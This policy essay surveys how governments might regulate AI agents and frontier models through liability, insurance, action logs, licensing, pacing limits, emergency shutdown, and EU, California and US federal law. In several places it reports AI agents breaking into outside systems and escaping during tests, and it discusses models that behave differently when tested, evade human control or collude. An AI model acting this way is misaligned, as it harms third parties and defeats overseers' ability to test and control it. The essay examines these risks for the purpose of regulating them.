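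The directive covers few of the accidents that agents are likely to cause. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket would need another legal route, such as a contract claim. It doesn't cover companies' losses either, so a European business in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

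Companies can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence could be important for agents that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A developer might argue that no available test would have found the problem. A claimant could answer that the 2026 incidents had made the danger well known, even if nobody could predict the next case.

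### Insurance

Insurance can cover damages that a company has too little money to pay. It can also encourage care if the premium depends on how safe the company is. In the earlier example, full insurance would cost 50 without monitoring and 20 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The company would save 30 in premiums by spending 20 on monitoring, even if its assets were only 200.

But the company would not buy that insurance voluntarily, because it expects to pay 20 in damages without insurance or monitoring and would pay 40 with both. Compulsory insurance removes the cheaper choice, but the insurer must also be able to check whether the company is monitoring. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the company saves nothing by monitoring.

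Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Legislators therefore need to decide who is liable for harm before they require anyone to buy insurance.

They also need insurers willing to sell it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A travel company whose general policy contains such an exclusion may have to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, possibly without realising it beforehand.

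Insurers have reasons to be cautious. They set car premiums using records of millions of past accidents, but they have few comparable records for agents. Claims could also arrive together, because a weakness in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. Spreading the risk across many travel companies helps much less if they all use that model.

If a government made insurance compulsory too soon, insurers could end up deciding who may use agents. Large developers could set money aside, while a company with five engineers might not find a policy it could afford. Legislators could begin with harms that insurers can count and limit, such as unauthorised payments, and require cover of perhaps £1 million. They could then raise the amount as claims data accumulate.

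Nuclear liability law is one model for larger harms. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if damages from an accident exceed that coverage. The law also caps what the industry has to pay. It made compensation available before there was a long accident record, but the cap leaves the public with the cost of the worst accidents unless Congress acts. Reactor operators are also few and easy to identify, unlike businesses that use AI agents.

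### Logs as evidence

An action log probably does more to make liability work than any other tool governments could build first, because it helps a court decide which company could have prevented an agent's mistake. Insurers can use the same records to compare customers' error rates.

The records have to exist before the accident. If a legislature passes a liability law this year and a logging rule two years later, victims of early accidents may have the right to sue but no evidence. Senator Warner's bill would require real-time records of an agent's actions and give the user access to them, according to DLA Piper (2026). That would help the traveller, but a hotel or another third party would still need a court order to see the log.

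A House bill would make companies report certain incidents and preserve forensic evidence, including a model's weights and telemetry (automatically recorded data on what a system did), according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. Preserving the weights lets investigators run the same model again after the company has replaced it. Replays are imperfect evidence, since a model may act differently on another run or detect that it is being tested. Investigators would still need the original log to establish what happened, and the weights would help them explain why.

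A court could also presume that missing records would have supported the victim. Deleting a log would then no longer help the company, and victims would not have to prove something that only the company could have recorded. For this to be fair, the law has to specify in advance which records companies must keep and for how long. Otherwise, a company that deleted passport scans to protect its customers might appear to have destroyed evidence.

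Registration would help the victim identify a defendant, and incident reports could show that a company had known of the same fault earlier. Standards would then make it easier for the court to decide what a careful company should have done. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give the US standards agency NIST a year to develop guidance on monitoring agents, testing their reliability and keeping tamper-proof logs. Even voluntary guidance could help a court judge whether a company had been careless. Claimants can already sue over mistakes as obvious as buying 40 tickets, so they would not have to wait for the guidance.

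### Trading liability for safety measures

Some proposals would reward companies that adopt such standards by protecting them from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes this "carrot" as immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. A company that fears lawsuits less might be more open about its problems.

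California's proposed SB 813 would have private organisations certify AI models and would shield the owners of certified models from many claims for injury and property damage. Material Tech objects that this would remove the main incentive for companies to make their models safe and place a heavy burden on the certifiers. In the worked example, a company with full immunity that spent 20 on monitoring would save nothing in damages, so the certificate would have to require monitoring, and someone would have to keep checking that it worked.

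If certification shields a company from lawsuits, an official or certifier must again know the right precaution, which is the problem liability was supposed to avoid. If the standard is poor, society also loses the protection of lawsuits. Shavell thought that compliance with regulation should not automatically protect a company, because the company may know of dangers that the rule leaves out. A safer compromise would exempt certified companies from punitive damages but still make them compensate victims. Legislators could also make the exemption expire when a company changes its model, and deny it to a company that hid a known fault.

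Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes a "net", a fund that would compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. This would suit small losses from agents, because a traveller who lost £80 could apply to the fund instead of hiring a lawyer. But if every company paid the same amount, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge each company according to its record of claims, but it would then need to know how many tasks each company's agents had completed and which agents had caused the losses.

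## Starting with licences and limits on pace

Lawsuits and incident reports come too late to reverse some harms. A compensation fund can repay a traveller who lost £80, but it can't undo an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, and a court can't retrieve a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Supporters of licensing therefore want developers to get permission before they release a dangerous model and, in some proposals, before they train one.

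A licence also moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. This delays some harmless models, and somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the developer whose model runs the travel agent has trained a more capable model. A licensing law first needs a trigger for when a developer has to apply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's June 2026 proposal, describes rules that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The travel company wouldn't have to apply.

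The developer then submits evidence, such as test results, a description of its safeguards and a report from an outside evaluator. Applicants tend to present their best results, so the agency also needs to see the tests that went badly and to repeat some of them.

Next, the agency approves the model, refuses it or asks for more evidence. The law has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will let models through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up harmless products for months if it counts as refusal.

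The agency can attach conditions to its approval. It might require the developer to offer the model only through the developer's own servers, or to block certain questions about viruses. The agency could then approve a model it would otherwise have to refuse.

Finally, the agency can withdraw the licence after an accident or a major change to the model. The travel company will then need notice or a substitute. Withdrawal does little once a developer has published the model's weights, so an agency needs stronger evidence before it allows publication than before it approves a hosted product.

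### From the 2023 framework to the aviation model

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in 2023. Their framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, covered "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence from an independent oversight body, a developer would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body would have had the power to audit applicants, and its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules.

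The framework set no level of danger at which the body would refuse a licence. A developer could have met the testing condition by running tests, whatever the results. The example is also out of date, since anyone can now download models that outperform GPT-4.

At first, Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53 over detailed rules, expecting the evidence they produced to help legislators write more precise rules later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

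By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for those rules, largely because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well AI could find weaknesses in software. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic would add fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue, but suggests that legislators could start with a lighter version and tighten it as evaluators gain experience. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

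OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every frontier model on time.

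### What regulators of aircraft and drugs could measure

The United States made aircraft certification compulsory under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. A federal committee had been directing research on flight since 1915. By 1926 engineers could calculate the load on a wing, test a model in a wind tunnel, and pile sandbags on a real wing until it broke, so an inspector who refused a certificate could often point to a part that was too weak. Crashes were also easy to notice, so officials could learn where their standards had failed.

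Drug approval began with less science. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Pharmacologists could already look for poisoning in animals, but they had no comparable standard method for showing that a drug worked, and the law didn't require companies to show this. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, became established only after the Second World War, and Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962.

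The 1938 law also had a deadline like the one in OpenAI's plan. A company could generally start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still asking for evidence when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The deadline did little damage here because Kelsey could reject an incomplete application. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

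In both industries, officials could measure an important danger, though not all of them, when approval became compulsory. AI testers are in a similar position with hacking and biological weapons. They can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but have more trouble showing that it doesn't. They have no comparable test for loss of control, and Khan finds no agreed way to measure either that or AI's progress in improving itself.

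The history of drug approval supports starting with the dangers that testers can detect and adding others as the science improves. But unlike drugs, some AI models may behave differently because they are being tested. Testers also have much less time to test a model. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, by which time a frontier model would be long out of date.

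Even experienced regulators depend on companies for evidence. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff do much of its certification work. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about software involved in the crashes. A new AI agency would probably depend on developers even more, because few people outside those companies know how to test a frontier model.

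### Amodei's November plan

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, which governments would need before they could enforce any limit.

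In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. Within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They had not agreed on what this would involve. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warned that without a workable definition of pacing, policymakers would adopt a flawed version.

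At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block training, internal use or release.
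3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to host them, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR.
4. **A speed limit on AI that builds its successors.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei presents these as parts of one law, not as stages. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

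The power to block training and internal use goes further than his June proposal, which concentrated on release. It could cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Because an agency can't test a model before training begins, it would have to judge the company's security, its monitoring and the behaviour of its previous model. It could also require tests during training and stop the training if the results were bad.

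According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while risk assessment is so undeveloped. Lifland still supports the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

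According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Leaving state laws in place also avoids a problem Khan found in OpenAI's plan. If Congress overrode those laws before federal testing was ready, developers could spend years under neither system.

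### What a 60-to-90-day wait would do

AI companies already use models to write code and prepare training data. Amodei worries about a later stage, when models build their successors without human involvement and each generation arrives faster. He proposes a wait, which Lifland quotes as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. As quoted, the rule wouldn't stop the developer from selling the new model to the travel company during the wait. It would have to stop a rival developer from buying access and using the model for its own research.

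The wait slows progress less than one might expect because researchers keep working with older models in the meantime. Suppose every model takes 60 days of research at the starting speed, and each finished model makes later research 20% faster. Without a wait, the developer finishes its tenth model after 302 days. With a 60-day wait before researchers can use each new model, it finishes after 377 days, a delay of 75 days.

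Forecasters have made more detailed estimates for several proposed limits.

| Limit | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months, to the same two points | Lifland |
| Six-week postponement of one model's initial training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

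Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimate a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his figures are. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

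Anthropic has already adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The delay may well be expensive, but Lifland's estimate suggests that it does little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic's other research continues.

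The wait is still useful as a rule a government could adjust. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theoretical speed limit depends on a regulator that resets the limit as it learns, and an agency with the power to lengthen the wait could do something similar.

### Limits that don't depend on a safety verdict

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making a developer's progress depend on whether it can convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that companies will press for approval, so auditors may approve dangerous models. Developers would also have less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave. Even a perfect test of releases, in Westover's view, would miss other dangers, such as the theft of research methods from a company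 with poor security.

Westover would start with limits that don't require judging each model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose restricting computing power. Companies would first have to disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then move some of it from capability research to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. However, companies would have a reason to relabel capability research as something else.

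Westover's objection is strongest for loss of control, where passing a test proves little. It is weaker for biological weapons, because an agency has good grounds to block a model if testers find it can guide a novice through making one.

### Regulating companies

A limit on research needs a trigger too, and computing power is becoming a poor one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that line, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it used more computing power to reason before answering.

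Training compute is also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include computing used for generating training data or for repeating work after a failed run. Developers could exploit these rules to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The rules could then apply to everything those firms do, including how they protect research secrets and guard against employees who might sabotage safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly.

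This approach suits AI agents, whose risks depend on their tools and permissions as well as the model. It would also cover agents that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic's June trigger is narrower because it applies only when both the company and the training run are large. It would miss a dangerous small model even from one of the richest developers.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. It would also leave out the travel company, so a government would still need other rules for businesses that use agents.

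### Emergency shutdown

A licensing agency has to predict harm, whereas an official with emergency powers can respond to harm in progress. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The article appeared on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face break-in.

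To use such a power quickly, officials would need a contact at the developer who could respond at any hour, and the developer would need a tested way to stop every running copy. Hadfield's proposed registers could help officials identify the right company. Officials should also be able to order something narrower than a full shutdown, such as cutting an agent's internet access. If every AI travel agent stopped at once, some customers would have paid for a hotel but not a flight.

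A shutdown order could expire after two weeks unless a court or agency renewed it. This would limit political abuse without making officials prove a model's danger in advance.

### Capture and antitrust

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Khan adds that mandatory audits and evaluations could become a cost that start-ups must pay to reach the frontier.

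A rule can be good even if a company has a commercial interest in it. American aircraft manufacturers supported federal regulation in the 1920s, partly to reassure passengers. But Sacks's objection is a good reason to limit officials' discretion. A 60-day wait for everyone leaves less room for favouritism than a licence that depends on an official's judgment, although the wait may help the leader stay ahead. For licences, a government could publish the reasons for each decision, allow appeals, and restrict officials from taking jobs at the companies they regulate.

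Antitrust law creates a different problem, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, but it risks losing customers to rivals that don't. If companies agree to slow down together, they may face an antitrust suit. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid this problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

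### China and open-weight models

A limit that applies only in the United States could help Chinese developers catch up. Amodei, whom Stanton quotes, would address this by combining domestic regulation with controls on chip exports, restrictions on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights and research secrets. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, because the American models available to distil and steal would be less capable.

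That argument makes a short delay easier to justify, but not an indefinite one. Westover puts the American lead at several months, and a 60-to-90-day wait could use up much of it if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek such an agreement. Amodei also supports cooperation with China, but expects more from careful development at home.

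Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what a national licence can do. An American agency can refuse to let an American company publish a model, but it can't recall one that a Chinese company has already put online. A licence may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability until a comparable open model appears. Governments could use that time to repair software or prepare for an epidemic. Anthropic recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes, monitoring for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, which would help no matter where the model came from.

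### What could work with present tests and staff

Several parts of these plans depend on facts that an inspector can already check, but others would require an agency to grant or refuse permission without a reliable standard.

| Power or duty | What officials have to establish | Could it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| Covering large developers | How much a company spends on AI | Yes, from audited accounts |
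| Risk assessments and incident reports | Whether the company filed complete documents | Largely, since SB 53 and EU rules provide templates |
| Waiting period | When training ended and whether researchers used the model | Yes, once the law defines which models count |
| Emergency shutdown | Whether a model is causing serious harm | Yes, for models that companies host |
| Blocking release over hacking or biological weapons | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | Partly, since tests can find the ability more easily than rule it out |
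| Blocking release over loss of control | Whether the model would evade human control in real use | No agreed test exists |
| Blocking training | Whether a future model would be too dangerous | Only for present faults, such as poor security |

The waiting period needs the most careful drafting. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release many small improvements and argue that none was significant. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait instead of its immediate predecessor.

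Staffing is less of an obstacle at the frontier than elsewhere, because there are so few companies. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. But the government still lacks much of the expertise and access it needs. Its intelligence agencies hold useful secrets about weapons and cyberattacks but have no workable way to share them with the people who test models.

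Until better tests exist, an agency could refuse to license a model that fails a specific test, without certifying that the models it does license are safe. If the wording of a federal licence implied that a model was safe, a business such as the travel company might remove its own spending cap, even though the agency had tested the model only for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

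## The order that governments have followed

Governments have tried several of these orders. The European Union passed a binding law and left the technical details for later. California rejected a strict bill, asked experts for advice and then passed a narrower law. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises and the courts.

### The European Union: law first, standards later

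The AI Act follows the usual pattern of European product safety law. Legislators set broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and standards bodies work out what a company has to do to meet them. Regulators then presume that a company following the official standards complies with the law. This works well for lifts and toys, which engineers have long known how to test. For AI, the standards bodies had to develop many of the tests while writing the standards.

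| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| April and August 2025 | The standards bodies miss their deadline, then an extended one |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the duties for high-risk systems |
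| 27 July 2026 | The delay becomes law |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems begin |

The Commission asked for the standards early, 15 months before the Act entered into force. The first, on quality management, took 41 months, and the rest were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have kept up to date.

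Other preparations were late too. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that introduced the delay, also mentions slow progress in setting up national authorities and systems for checking compliance. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that several countries had yet to name an enforcement body. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove that their systems were accurate enough without a standard to follow or, in some countries, a regulator to consult.

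The deadline for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to comply with the rules moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The later deadline for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts, moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies therefore had no legal certainty about the delay until six days before the first deadline, and those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

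The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council, which represents EU governments. Under the Commission's plan, companies would have been less likely to face duties without standards. But industry supplies most members of the committee that writes the standards, and a company that expects to gain from delay has little reason to hurry. With fixed dates, companies can't postpone the duties by delaying the standards, though the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready.

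In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. She is right that postponing a duty does not make it clearer. The extra time will help only if the standards bodies finish the remaining standards, and their record so far is poor.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, began on time. Legislators had added them late in the negotiations and knew that formal standards would take too long, so they provided for a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, more than a thousand people and organisations took part, and the code was ready after nine months, in July 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

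The code is less demanding than a finished standard would be. Developers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" and explain their choices. Critics also complained that American developers had privileged access to the drafters. It is also easier to write rules for a few dozen developers than for every company that makes a high-risk system. Even so, the temporary code let one part of the law start while another waited for standards.

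### How the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues published their study of the Act in March 2026 and revised it in July. Their main criticism is that the Act regulates individual models and systems, when much of an agent's risk depends on what people let it do and where it works.

If the travel company started using its booking agent to screen job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties, because the law lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under the 2026 amendments, the agent's original provider would have to help the company comply, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But if the company instead gave the agent access to every customer's payment card, the agent's legal category would stay the same, no matter how much more damage it could do.

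The categories are also hard to apply. In an earlier study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not firmly classify nearly 40%. The Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses. A company selling a general assistant would therefore have to restrict what customers could do with it or accept the heavier duties.

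Some of those duties suit simpler products better than agents. A company can measure the accuracy of face-recognition software because each answer is right or wrong, but an agent planning a weekend in Lisbon could produce many acceptable plans. The Act also requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely, but an automatic stop works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it.

Two regulators may have to investigate the same accident. If the travel company's agent runs on an OpenAI model, a national authority generally supervises the agent and the EU's AI Office supervises the model. OpenAI makes both the agent and the model for Dots, so the AI Office would usually supervise both. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information in the AI Office or another central body, because no single company or authority sees enough of what agents do to one another.

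The AI Office would need more people for that. The experts who led work on the code recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit alone, when the whole office had 125 staff. METR employs about 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test frontier models.

These criticisms are convincing as a reading of the law, but they are predictions about how it will work, since the high-risk duties have not begun. They apply less to the code of practice, which requires developers to test models with the tools an agent would use and to consider risks such as collusion between AI systems. The code still doesn't require specific controls for agents, such as an emergency stop.

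### The first attempt at enforcement

Two months after gaining its powers, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the agents that had broken into outside systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

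A spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less clear that the Commission can punish these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about what the Act covers. The Commission could answer that developers of the most capable models must assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. If it loses that argument, the EU's binding law won't cover some of the most serious agent incidents so far.

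The law has still helped officials, because OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the Commission's questions whether or not they wanted to publish the details. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to go further and build the capacity to check what developers say about their own models.

### California: a veto, a report and a narrower law

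California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

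That month Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to organise an expert report. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished the report in June. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but they made recommendations on transparency that legislators could use. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

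The new law kept the safety plans and a duty to report incidents, but dropped the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Waiting a year improved the evidence, but it also changed the law's purpose from preventing dangerous releases to learning about them. Lobbying contributed to some of the later cuts, so the final text doesn't show what the experts' evidence alone would have supported.

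Other governments have copied the approach, which is its clearest result so far. New York amended its RAISE Act to match SB 53 closely, and Illinois has a similar law. Less is known about the effect on safety, because the first public totals of incident reports are not due until 1 January 2027 and the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 1047, the vetoed bill, might have covered the break-in. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident in which a model acted on its own, outside a user's request, and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in increased that risk, but the bill didn't require a death or serious injury. California is now considering a broader definition of a reportable incident, which it might have had from the start if the bill had become law.

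### The US federal government: promises, courts and unfinished bills

Federal policy has gone from voluntary commitments to binding rules and back. Leading developers made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. President Biden's executive order added reporting requirements that October, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then the administration has preferred to let companies regulate themselves and let people sue when something goes wrong.

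The US federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His stated reason was that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down.

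The White House accord of September 2026 continued this approach after the summer's break-ins. Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation, though the accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Its main advantage was speed, since OpenAI announced four outside assessors 48 days after signing, while the EU's first standard took more than three years. But Sam Altman had promised to host evaluators two weeks before the accord, so it is hard to say how much the accord added.

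Congress has been slower and has not enacted a general law on frontier models or agents, though members have proposed laws on liability for hacking, emergency shutdowns, tamper-proof logs and much else. One of the broader proposals, the draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes incident reporting and implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models.

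Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. They will control the committees in the new Congress, so they can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's agreement. To pass a law, they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

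### States first, then one federal law

OpenAI has proposed an order it calls "reverse federalism". States would first try out rules for frontier models, and Congress would then turn the parts the states agree on into a national law that displaces state laws covering the same risks. States could still make rules on other subjects, such as protecting children. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI treats the laws in California, New York and Illinois as proof that the first stage has worked.

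There is a good case for a national law. A model that is dangerous in one state is dangerous in the others, and a federal agency can use classified information about weapons that is unavailable to California. Developers would also have one set of rules to follow. But New York has shown that states can align their laws voluntarily, which weakens the argument that only overriding state laws can prevent them from conflicting.

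In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan thinks the main problem with OpenAI's blueprint is the order in which the federal system would be built. OpenAI describes the displacement of state law in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the federal system would need.

| Part of the blueprint | What it needs first | What existed in June 2026 |
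|---|---|---|
| Displacing state laws | An act of Congress | Congress could pass one at any time |
| Published safety reports | A common format | Templates from SB 53 and the EU code |
| Incident reports | A definition of a critical incident | No settled definition |
| Testing by CAISI before release | Methods, skilled staff and secure computers | No agreed method for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself |
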